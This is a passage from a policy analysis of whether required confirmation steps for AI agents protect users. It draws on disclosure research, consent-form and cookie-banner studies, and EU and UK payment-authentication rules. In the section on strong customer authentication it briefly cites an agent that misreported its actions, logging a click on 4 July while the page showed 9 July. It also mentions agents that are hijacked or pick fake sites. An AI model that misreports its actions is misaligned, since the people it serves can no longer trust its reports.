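The same point weakens Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reasoning from their evidence. They describe a long series of steps that lawmakers, firms and readers must all get right, and cite studies showing that people fail at one step or another. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 per cent of readers manage each of four steps (finding, understanding, remembering and applying the information) and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. About 41 per cent then manage all four. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would see a method that fails most readers, while Craswell would ask what the 41 per cent gained and what the disclosure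 cost everyone. Among the studies they cite, he found none that weighed a disclosure's total costs against its total benefits and found a net loss. If he is right, their claim that the costs generally far exceed the benefits goes beyond their evidence. In their 2015 reply to critics, they still don't say how large a benefit would be enough.

This matters a good deal for confirmations, which can be worth having before large payments even if many harmful proposals get through.

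Craswell also separates two aims of disclosure. Let *s* be a product's true safety and *r* a buyer's estimate of it. A static disclosure is meant to help people choose among existing products, so it succeeds by moving *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure is meant to give firms a reason to improve their products, so *r* must change by about as much as *s* does (∂*r*/∂*s* should be close to 1). If buyers notice only half of an improvement, the firm gets credit for only half and will invest too little.

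A confirmation step is mainly static, since it is meant to make the user's understanding of one action match the action itself. It might also have a small dynamic effect. A person who sees every hotel an agent proposes will find out fairly soon if the agent chooses badly, and may switch to a better agent. This effect lasts only while the person keeps looking at the proposals.

*Disclosure as Distribution*, a response from the same symposium as Craswell's article, points out that some people support disclosure out of respect for autonomy, whatever it does to decisions. For them, these measurements don't matter much, because a firm that informs its customer has met a moral obligation even if the customer throws the notice away. Someone could defend confirmation steps in the same way, on the grounds that nobody should spend a person's money without asking. This position is coherent, but it doesn't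 help a regulator choose how many questions to require.

### Disclosure in place of regulation

Other critics accept that disclosure fails but blame a different cause. One contributor to The Regulatory Review, who calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating", sees useless notices as the result of a law that lets firms bind people to terms they would never expect. In the essay's example, a buyer drives a new car home under a loan that the dealer hasn't yet placed with a lender. The dealer can later cancel the deal or demand worse terms, by which time the buyer may have traded in the old car. A clearer form wouldn't stop the dealer from doing this. Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar’s & Schneider’s Book on Disclosure* points to a related criticism by the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who objects that lawmakers often mandate disclosures because of what firms put in their fine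 print when nobody stops them.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider share part of this complaint, since they too want to deny lawmakers an easy way to avoid hard problems. But they write that a failed mandate doesn't necessarily need a replacement, and they trust ratings, advisers and large retailers to protect consumers more than these critics do. The same disagreement would apply to AI agents. If people approved whatever an agent proposed, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reasoning would support dropping the confirmation step, while the critics' reasoning would support limits on what the agent may do or on what the provider may put in its terms.

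### The premises applied to a confirmation step

A law requiring confirmation would appeal to lawmakers for much the same reasons as a disclosure law, because it costs the state little and leaves the decision to the consumer. Bad news would also tend to lengthen the list of actions it covers. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, a legislator can propose a question before every deletion, but the news is unlikely to cover a family that has had to answer too many questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe the same asymmetry in disclosure laws. But people can ignore a privacy notice and carry on, while a confirmation step halts the task. Every extra question gives users and providers a reason to complain, so the list might grow more slowly than mandated disclosures have. We could find out only by counting the required questions over some years.

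Long texts should be less of a problem for confirmations. The doctor with the aspirin has to guess which facts a patient might care about, but an agent about to book a hotel already has the price, the dates and the name, which fit on one line. The provider still writes that line, though, and may earn more if the person agrees. It can call a commission a "partner offer", much as the health plans praised their own incentives. It can also put the hotel's full terms behind a link, so that a person who agrees to the price also agrees to the terms. Specific confirmations therefore weaken this premise for prices and dates, but much less for fare conditions or data sharing, which remain long and hard to understand however late they appear.

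The premise about readers loses the most force when applied to confirmations. In Chris Consumer's day, the garage rings to tell Chris what his repair will cost and waits for his answer, which is effectively a confirmation step. Ben-Shahar and Schneider remark that this, for once, is information Chris readily understands and really wants. They also concede that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, and that very simple information can work, such as the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. The price of a hotel room is this kind of information, since it takes little literacy to understand and the reader doesn't have to remember it.

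However, people can understand a question and still approve something they don't want. Chris thinks the repair is too expensive but agrees to it because he can't easily tow the car to another garage. An employee whose agent has just assembled a whole trip is in a similar but milder position, since refusing may mean starting again at higher fares.

Asking for confirmation just before an action may also help less than it seems to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider include real-time disclosure among the methods lawmakers have already tried. A mortgage closing stops until the borrower signs, just as an AI agent stops for confirmation, yet they describe bored closing agents who urge people to sign without reading.

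The pause also doesn't make people want to decide. Someone who hands a task to an agent has already shown some wish to be rid of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe patients who like their doctor to propose and explain a treatment, and who then give a largely symbolic confirmation. People deal with AI agents in an uncomfortably similar way. The arrangement serves patients well if the doctor is competent and on their side, but then the doctor's competence and loyalty protect them, and their "yes" adds very little.

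Accumulation looks like a worse problem for confirmations than for disclosures. Most people take out a mortgage only a few times in their lives. The Lisbon trip seemed to need four questions, so a person who gave an agent ten tasks of that size every week would answer about 2,000 questions a year, on top of the notices that Chris already faces. Keeping each question short reduces overload but not accumulation. With agents, the number of consequential actions is also no longer limited by how much time a person has to carry them out.

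The argument may apply less strongly to confirmations, for two reasons. People who approve similar purchases every week may learn what a normal price looks like, so practice could partly offset habituation. A provider also controls all of its own agent's questions and can leave out the trivial ones, whereas nobody has that control over the stack of mortgage forms. But a law that required questions for a long list of actions would remove some of the provider's control. It would also apply to every agent a person uses, and no provider has a reason to limit its own questions to save the person's attention for another provider's.

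The premise about harm applies to confirmations almost unchanged. A parliament that has required a question before each payment may see less need to limit what an agent can spend. A click on "yes" also looks more like a decision than an unread notice does, so a provider can more easily use it to make the customer bear a loss. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure most helps the educated and well-off, who need it least. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal could have this effect, because careful consumers would set sensible limits for their agents, while hurried ones would accept whatever got them through setup.

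### Officials who oversee algorithms

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a parallel argument about people who must check a machine's decisions. Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them. Second, because they can't, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for mistakes from agencies and vendors to the person overseeing the algorithm.

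Lawmakers still favor such requirements. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. Green's doubt also applies to the EU AI Act's expectation that overseers will stay alert to over-reliance.

The claim that people can't do the job may be less true of confirmations. An official who reviews an algorithm's estimate that a stranger will commit a crime has no independent way to know the answer, but an employee who wanted to travel on 4 July knows that 9 July is wrong. Even without training, users are the best judges of errors about their own wishes. They are probably in a worse position than the official, who at least does this work every day, when the problem is something they can't see, such as a fake website or a better offer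 that the agent left out.

The second flaw depends on the first. A provider could fairly call the confirmation step a safeguard if users caught most of an agent's mistakes, but otherwise the step lets the provider release an agent that makes frequent mistakes, on the grounds that a person approves everything it does. A regulator therefore needs to know how well people check an agent's actions before it can tell whether requiring confirmation will make agents safer. Green treats how much oversight can improve as "an open empirical question".

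### What data can settle

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case is also empirical. Researchers can measure how many people notice and understand a confirmation question, how often they answer it correctly and how quickly their attention declines. According to Craswell, a good study of a disclosure would report the shares of people whose beliefs became more accurate, became less accurate or stayed the same, and then weigh the gains against the drawbacks. An equivalent study of a confirmation step would measure how often people approve unsafe and legitimate actions, and compare those rates with the rates for an agent that never asks. Both of that agent's rates are in effect 100 per cent, because it carries out everything it proposes.

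Data can't settle how large a benefit justifies the interruption, or whether firms owe people a question regardless of its effects. The claim that confirmation rules would displace better ones is empirical, but much harder to test than the claims about readers. Researchers can show people the same proposal with and without a warning, but they can't observe what a parliament would have passed if it had never required the question.

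## What studies of loan terms, privacy notices and consent forms found

A disclosure can fail because people never open it, misunderstand it, or understand it but carry on as before. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) treats reading and acting as separate conditions and tests each with data on software shoppers. A confirmation step might get people to open a notice, but it does much less for someone who reads it and can't understand it.

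### Terms that almost nobody opens

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. The study checked whether the careful readers that some economists rely on to defend standard contracts exist. These economists argue that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because a seller who wants their business has to offer decent terms to all.

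In 2009 the American Law Institute, which drafts model legal principles, approved a recommendation that online software sellers make buyers press "I agree" beside the licence text. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* compared sellers that already did this with sellers that only linked to the licence. Across 47,399 households and 81 retailers, requiring the click raised readership by about 0.36 per cent, which seems to mean fewer than four extra readers per 1,000 shoppers. The study generously counted anyone who spent one second on the licence page as a reader, although the average licence ran to 2,300 words. The sellers had chosen their own formats, so this wasn't an experiment, but a large effect would probably have been visible anyway.

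Marotta-Wurgler concludes that people skip reading licences because they expect to gain too little, not because licences take effort to find. Those people may well be right. An earlier comparison of 515 software licences found that sellers who revealed their terms only after payment offered terms no more one-sided than other sellers did. A shopper who reads a licence also can't change it. Reading a confirmation has a more obvious payoff, because an employee who notices that an agent has picked the wrong hotel can refuse and get the right one.

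Showing people the text doesn't ensure that they read it either. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74 per cent chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they would take at least 15 minutes to read. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 98 per cent of participants missed these clauses, and 93 per cent agreed to the terms.

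The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, as the law professor Jeff Sovern notes, and they had little at stake. People might check a payment from their own account more carefully. Still, everyone had the terms on screen, so the failure came after the terms were open. Those who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may have put them off, or people who were already suspicious may have read for longer.

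### Cookie banners and the preset answer

Cookie banners resemble confirmation steps more than licences do, because they present users with a question. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three field experiments run on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. The 82,890 visitors saw different versions of a real banner, and the site applied their choices.

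The first experiment varied the banner's position. In the bottom left corner, where it tended to cover the text people had come to read, 37.1 per cent of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9 per cent for a narrow bar at the top of the page.

The second experiment varied the choices and the presets. Some banners listed the purposes of the cookies, or the companies behind them, with a box for each. Around 30 per cent of mobile visitors and 10 per cent of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, but fewer than 0.1 per cent did when they were empty. Utz and colleagues compared this with about three million records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites. In those records, 98.84 per cent of users accepted when the boxes were ticked and 5.59 per cent when they were empty.

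Visitors' real preferences can't have differed that much between two versions of the same banner, so most people seem to have submitted whatever the banner proposed. The median visitor who responded took four or five seconds with a simple banner and seven or eight with a detailed one. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked said they did so because the banner annoyed them. Only 110 people answered the survey, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about clicks.

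Changing the wording in the third experiment had little effect. Visitors responded slightly more often to notices with the word "cookies" than to those with "your data", and a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

These results suggest that if the provider designs the question, a click on "Approve" may mostly reflect that design rather than what the user wanted. They also give regulators some hope, because boxes left unticked by default protected people who had no intention of studying the banner.

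### Forms that people read and misunderstand

People who join a medical trial have better reason to pay attention, because the decision concerns their health, and a member of staff normally talks them through the form before they sign. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what participants or their guardians had understood, and found no improvement over 30 years. The best-understood point was the freedom to withdraw at any time, which 75.8 per cent understood. Only 52.1 per cent understood that chance would decide which treatment they received, and 54.9 per cent could name at least one risk.

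Some of the studies questioned people immediately after they consented and others years later, so the figures mix failures to understand with forgetting. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, an updated review by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), also found that most participants understood the basics, such as confidentiality and the right to withdraw. But it estimated that 39.4 per cent understood randomisation and 4.8 per cent understood placebos. Tam and colleagues had estimated 53.3 per cent for placebos. A gap that large probably comes more from which studies each team pooled, and how, than from a fall in understanding.

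Plainer writing can improve understanding of consent forms, within limits. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, rewrote the 21-page form from a real stroke-prevention trial as two plainer versions, of 14 pages and three pages. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to one version each and asked them to imagine that they were patients. Timers on each page encouraged full reading, and participants could not look back at the form while answering the 14 questions. Readers of the original got 65.7 per cent right, compared with 79.3 per cent for the 14-page version and 69.3 per cent for the three-page version. The three-page result was not significantly better than the original.

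However, people who read the shorter, three-page form were more likely to want more information about the trial's procedures. A one-line confirmation can also leave out details the user needs. For example, "Book Hotel Lisboa, £420?" is easy to understand, but it omits that the room is non-refundable.

More than 93 per cent of readers felt well informed, whichever form they had read. Users surveyed by a provider might therefore give excellent ratings to confirmation questions they misunderstand.

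In two trials of consent procedures, participants who watched a video scored about the same as those who did not. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026) reports a randomised trial that added one of three kinds of video to a written consent form. Of 884 participants, 86.4 per cent got at least five of seven questions right, with no meaningful difference between text alone and text with video. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025) reports a trial with young people in which the average score was 25.4 with either a video or the standard process. In that trial, 14.7 per cent did not understand why they were signing the form.

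In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), participants answered about 90 per cent of the factual questions correctly with either video or written consent, but only about 35 per cent correctly answered the one question that required an inference. One question is thin evidence, but the result fits the worry that a traveller could understand the words "Share passport number with booking partner" and still not know what might follow from agreeing.

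### A better mortgage form

In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, a staff study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested the forms that lenders then had to give borrowers. They first interviewed 36 people who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months and had brought their loan documents with them. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they believed or carried penalties they didn't know about. Some appeared to learn this during the interview. A number had spent considerable time comparing offers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their misunderstandings.

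They then gave 819 recent borrowers the papers for two hypothetical loans, half of them on the existing forms and half on a new three-page form that put all the main costs on its first page. People answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80 per cent with the new one. The improvement was uneven, as the share of people who got some of the items wrong shows.

| What people had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with new form |
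|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

Credit insurance on a mortgage is like the travel insurance box that an agent leaves ticked. Most people missed the charge when it was buried in the form, but most found it when the form stated it clearly and explained that it was optional. The clearer form helped borrowers with subprime loans, which lenders make to people with weaker credit, about as much as it helped other borrowers.

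These results count against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that simplification makes almost no difference. But a form can improve people's answers on a test without changing which mortgage they choose. The participants were not choosing a real loan, had only a few pages to look at, and knew they would soon be asked questions. Even then, almost a quarter of those with the new form could not tell which loan was cheaper.

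Emanuel and colleagues argue that bad consent forms survive partly because sponsors and hospitals are preoccupied with legal protection, and because institutions insist on including stock paragraphs. In both fields, good wording existed long before it became normal. A rule that required confirmations but left the wording to providers could have similar results.

### Asking people to repeat the information back

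Some clinicians use a method called teach-back. They explain a procedure, ask the patient to explain it in their own words, correct any mistakes and ask again. This is better evidence of understanding than a nod, because the patient has to take in some of the explanation to repeat it.

*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, describes the surgical evidence as limited but encouraging. Written leaflets, videos and digital tools had produced some improvement or none. Interactive methods appeared to work better, particularly those that tested patients or had them repeat the information. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, tried the method in a role-played conversation about removing a gallbladder and, as the title indicates, judged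 it a success. This is early evidence at best, because a person playing a patient doesn't have a real patient's fear or pain.

Few staff seem to use teach-back routinely. The review cites a 2021 survey in which only 17 per cent of trainee hospital doctors said they regularly asked patients to repeat their discharge plans. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88 per cent of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions, and only 35 per cent used teach-back. A separate analysis of 82 recorded consent conversations found that nobody confirmed the participant's understanding in nearly 83 per cent of them.

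"Do you have any questions?" is a weak check, because people who have missed something often don't know what to ask. An agent's "Shall I go ahead?" has the same weakness. The equivalent of teach-back would be asking the traveller to enter the flight date before the agent books. That would take longer, but software wouldn't skip the step for lack of time.

### Two attempts to change borrowing

Understanding a disclosure does little good if it doesn't change what people do. The US CARD Act of 2009 both required disclosures to credit card borrowers and restricted lenders, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

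Since February 2010, a US law has required monthly credit card statements to show how long it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments, what that would cost, and the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. The law also restricted several fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the law's effects with records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The law exempted small business cards, which are otherwise very similar to consumer cards, so the researchers compared changes in the two types of card over the same period.

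The repayment notice had a small but detectable effect, raising the share of accounts paying at the 36-month rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved borrowers at most $57 million a year in interest. The fee limits saved them $11.9 billion a year, more than 200 times as much, and cardholders with low credit scores gained the most. Banks had warned that they would raise other charges to compensate, but the researchers found no sign of it. They couldn't rule out that higher interest offset up to 61 per cent of the savings, but even then borrowers would have kept more than $4.5 billion a year.

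It isn't clear at which step the notice failed. Many banks put it only in the full PDF statement, so people who managed their accounts online may never have seen it. Others may have read it but lacked the money to pay more. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the people who switched to the suggested payment would otherwise have paid less or more.

One of the fee limits barred banks from charging cardholders for exceeding their credit limit unless they had explicitly agreed to such fees in advance. Part of the $11.9 billion in savings may therefore have come from requiring banks to ask cardholders first and to treat no answer as a refusal.

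The payday loan experiment is the best evidence that information alone can change what borrowers do. Payday lenders advance a few hundred dollars until the borrower's next payday, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. Lenders already had to disclose the annual percentage rate, which is typically well over 400 per cent. But Bertrand and Morse (2009) surveyed 185 borrowers by phone for *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, and about half said they didn't know the rate. Many of the others said it was around 15 per cent, apparently confusing the rate with the fee. When asked what a $300 loan would cost over three months, most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay period.

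In 2008 Bertrand and Morse had staff at 77 stores of a national chain hand over the cash in specially printed envelopes. They varied the message at random by store and day:

- one envelope set a payday loan's annual rate of 443 per cent beside the rates for credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages;
- another gave the fees on a $300 loan in dollars, rising from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, beside $2.50 to $15 for the same debt on a credit card;
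- a third showed how many times people typically renewed a loan before paying it off.

A control group received the company's ordinary envelope. The study used the lender's records to track who borrowed again over roughly the next four months. Borrowers in the control group took out a loan in 54 per cent of pay periods. The dollar message cut this by 5.9 percentage points, a fall of about 11 per cent, and reduced the average amount borrowed by $55 per pay period. At the usual fee, that saved each borrower $8 or $9 per pay period for the cost of printing an envelope. The other two messages also reduced the amounts borrowed, but their effect on whether people borrowed at all was less consistent. A savings planner included in some of the envelopes had no effect.

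Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly, which doesn't fit the claim that disclosure mainly helps the educated. Most people who received the dollar message kept borrowing at much the same rate, but the envelope seems well worth using under Craswell's test, which weighs benefits against costs.

Only about a fifth of the borrowers whom staff approached agreed to take part. The records covered only one lender, so some people may have moved to a competitor undetected, although the effect was just as large in the small group of stores with few or no rivals nearby. As Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out, the experiment also held the lender's behaviour fixed. A lender that had to use such envelopes for years would lose money whenever they worked, and its staff could easily learn to say that the figures didn't apply to a quick loan.

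### The restaurant grades

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows are the usual example of a disclosure that works. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and reported that restaurants' inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20 per cent.

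In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the hospital data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced admissions. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades came in, so admissions there were bound to drop afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Restaurants may still have cleaned their kitchens in response to the grades, but the health benefit that made the example famous is now too doubtful to be the basis of a case for a confirmation rule.

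### What set the successes apart

Giving people a simple dollar figure when they are about to make the decision again does not always change what they do. The payday envelope did this and reduced borrowing, but the credit card notice also did it and had little effect.

Several things may explain the difference. The envelope corrected a particular mistake, since many borrowers had not added up the fees over several pay periods. It carried one message and staff handed it to the borrower, whereas the card notice was one item in a statement that many people never opened. Payday borrowers could act on the message by borrowing less, but cardholders had to find extra money. The payday borrowers had also volunteered for a study. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered most.

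Unticked cookie boxes and limits on card fees produced larger changes than the other measures, and neither relied on people reading carefully. Requiring a click had almost no effect by itself. Rewritten mortgage and consent forms improved understanding by 14 to 19 percentage points, but the people tested were not making real decisions.

This evidence suggests that confirmation questions are better when they point out a likely mistake, such as "You asked for 4 July, but this booking is for 9 July", than when they merely restate the transaction. It also suggests that what happens when the user answers without thinking will matter at least as much as the wording.

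### A question that blocks the action

None of these studies tested a prompt that blocks one specific action until the user answers. Utz and colleagues listed blocking as a feature worth studying in their work on banners, but the website's owner asked them not to block access. The payday borrowers read their envelopes after the lender had approved the loan, so the message could affect only later loans. The "I agree" button for software did block the purchase, but it covered a long contract that the buyer could only accept or reject as a whole.

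The NameDrop study comes closest to measuring an unsafe approval rate. In it, 93 per cent of participants accepted terms containing a condition that no sensible person would accept. No second group was shown harmless terms, so we don't know the legitimate approval rate and can't tell whether participants were any less likely to accept harmful terms than harmless ones.

People in these studies also read about matters that somebody else had decided, such as a lender's fees or the design of a trial, and they had to learn something new before they could object. Noticing that an agent has picked the wrong date is easier than any task in these studies, and their results don't show how often people would notice.

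## What happened where the law already requires a step before acting

Several laws already block a particular act until someone completes a required step. European banks must hold most electronic payments until the payer approves them, and web shops in the EU must label the button that commits a customer to pay. Some health authorities require surgical teams to stop and run through a checklist. For a few months from September 2006, Illinois held up certain mortgages until a counsellor had reviewed them. All of these cases involved real money or real patients.

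### Approving a payment

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, banks and card issuers must apply strong customer authentication (SCA) to most electronic payments. The payer has to supply independent proofs of identity from two of three categories: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

Online payments carry an extra requirement called dynamic linking. Article 5 of the technical standards, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to make the approval code specific to both. If either changes afterwards, the code stops working. When an employee approves "Hotel Lisboa, €420" in a banking app, nobody can use that approval to send €4,200 or to pay somebody else. The bank takes the wording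 of the approval request from the payment itself. An agent that misreports its actions, like the one that logged a click on 4 July while the page showed 9 July, therefore can't misstate the price in that request. But the request covers only the amount and the payee, so the wrong date would still get through.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment firms across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, card payments within the EEA in 2024 had twice the fraud rate when made without strong customer authentication (SCA) as when made with it. For card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require SCA, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without it. Overall, fraud rates on card payments to recipients outside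 the EEA were about 17 times those on domestic ones.

These figures compare different payments made in the same years. They can't show what changed when the rule took effect, because the data start in 2022, when it was already in force. The doubled rate also combines in-store and online purchases. By value, card fraud was 13 times as common online as in person, so part of the gap may come from where people paid. Chip cards, which are hard to counterfeit, also reduced fraud in the same region.

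Bank transfers that used SCA had more fraud than those that didn't, the reverse of the pattern for cards. The EBA and ECB attribute this to selection, since banks can skip SCA for transfers between a customer's own accounts and for those made through secure corporate systems, which criminals rarely target. That explanation is sensible, but selection could also account for some of the lower fraud on card payments that used SCA.

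Strong customer authentication (SCA) probably stops a good deal of card fraud, even when nobody reads the prompt carefully. A thief with a stolen card number fails because they don't have the victim's phone. If the thief instead persuades the victim to make the payment, the victim can supply the phone, PIN and fingerprint, so the step offers only a last chance to check the amount and payee.

Criminals increasingly trick payers into making transfers themselves. Such payments accounted for 65 per cent of the value of transfer fraud in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24 per cent to €2.5 billion over the same period, so these payments grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) concludes that strong customer authentication (SCA) remains effective against the frauds it was designed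 for, and that the manipulation of payers will need new measures.

An agent's mistake resembles the trick more than the theft, because the genuine customer approves it. The payment figures therefore support confirmation steps best where somebody has hijacked the agent or altered the payment, and much less where the agent has simply chosen wrongly. They also don't show what share of unsafe payments people approve, because they leave out the frauds that payers noticed and refused.

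A customer's approval of a payment also affects who bears the loss from fraud. Customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38 per cent for card fraud. The EBA attributes this mainly to scams in which users started the payment themselves. The UK now requires banks to reimburse most victims of these scams.

### Checking the payee's name

Name checks give payers a better clue that they are being tricked. The payer enters a name and an account number, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the two match, and the payer sees a match, a close match or no match. The payer may go ahead whatever the result.

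The UK's Payment Systems Regulator required the six largest banking groups to introduce such a service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and later extended the duty to most other payment firms. Most payment firms in the euro area have had to offer the check for both standard and instant transfers since 9 October 2025, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*. Instant transfers were a particular worry because their number grew by 98 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175 per cent.

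There is good reason to expect a name check to help, because it tells payers something they couldn't have known instead of repeating what they just typed, as a plain "Are you sure?" does. But the national figures don't settle whether it helps. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put losses from payments that customers were tricked into making at £456 million in 2019 and £583 million in 2021, after the largest banks had introduced the check. The pandemic had moved a lot of shopping and crime online by then, and losses might have risen further without the check. Irish losses to payment fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026), but the euro-area rule applied for only the last 12 weeks of that year.

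The check also has gaps. A fraudster can open an account in the fake shop's name, or warn the victim that the name won't match because the payment goes to "our accountant". An agent widens the first gap, because if it picks a fake hotel site and copies the payee's name from the page, the name will match the account. But the check should catch an agent that mistypes an account number.

### When an agent starts the payment

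If the user approves each payment in a banking app, authentication rules apply to a purchase found by an agent much as they do to any other. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) confirms that payments started by agents in the EU remain under the existing Payment Services Directive and the strong customer authentication (SCA) standards, with no separate rules for agents.

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is an obstacle when the user wants the agent to pay alone, because it relies on a person to provide a fingerprint, enter a PIN or answer a prompt. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) says that none of the UK or EU rules explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a person. One workaround is for the user to complete SCA once and for the agent to receive a digital token, limited in time and scope, which it presents with later payments.

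Dynamic linking, which requires a code matched to an exact amount and payee, works badly when an employee approves "up to £900 on travel this week", because neither is known yet. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that regulators could split authorisation into two stages. The user would first approve the limits, and a later check would establish, without another human decision, whether each payment stayed within them.

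Card customers can already go through strong customer authentication once and allow a merchant to charge the card later. In 2024, fraud on these merchant-initiated payments was between 0.12 and 0.15 per cent by value, against 0.09 per cent for online card payments as a whole. The merchants that use this method aren't typical, so the difference doesn't measure how much fraud is added by leaving out a confirmation step, but it does suggest some caution about permissions given in advance.

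Regulators are moving away from asking users to confirm every payment. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that people can realistically oversee everything an agent does, according to Pinsent Masons. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, cites a review that found the strong customer authentication (SCA) standards had reduced fraud but created burdensome friction. The government plans to revoke the SCA regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more outcomes-based rules, and it asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that in October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

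The EU is also rewriting its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, but that Parliament still has to vote.

### The button that says you must pay

In the early 2010s, many Germans discovered that a recipe site or route planner they thought was free had signed them up for a subscription. Germany responded in August 2012 with a rule about the order button, and the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has applied a similar rule since June 2014. The button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. The trader must also show the total price and the main features of the purchase just before the customer clicks.

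If the order button doesn't make clear that the consumer will have to pay, the consumer is not bound by the order. In a 2022 case before the EU's Court of Justice, a man had reserved four double rooms through Booking.com by clicking a German button that meant "complete booking". He never turned up, and the hotel claimed €2,240. The Court held that only the words on the button count, and left the German court to decide whether people would understand from the word "booking" alone that they will have to pay.

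Good measurements of the rule's effect are hard to find. German consumer advisers reported that the classic subscription trap declined after 2012, but they had no comparison group, and prosecutors were also pursuing the operators. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a conviction for attempted fraud over one of the route planners.

If the rule did work, it was probably partly because of the penalty, and not only because people read the button carefully. The traps depended on sending invoices to people who hadn't noticed a price. Once the law cancelled the debt, a trader with a misleading button had nothing to collect, even from customers who never looked at it. The label is now so familiar that few shoppers can be giving it much thought, but the penalty applies whether or not they read it.

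This protection is awkward to apply to agents because an agent will click even a perfectly labelled button without the user seeing the words. Under a comparable rule for confirmation steps, a user would not be bound by a purchase if the agent misdescribed it when asking for confirmation.

### Mortgage reviews in Chicago

In September 2006 Illinois began a pilot in ten zip codes on the south-west side of Chicago. Borrowers with low credit scores, and some others who chose risky loans, had to review their mortgage offer with a counsellor before they could complete the loan. The lender paid for the session. The counsellor recorded the findings in a state database, but the borrower was still free to take the loan. The requirement applied to state-licensed lenders and exempted banks.

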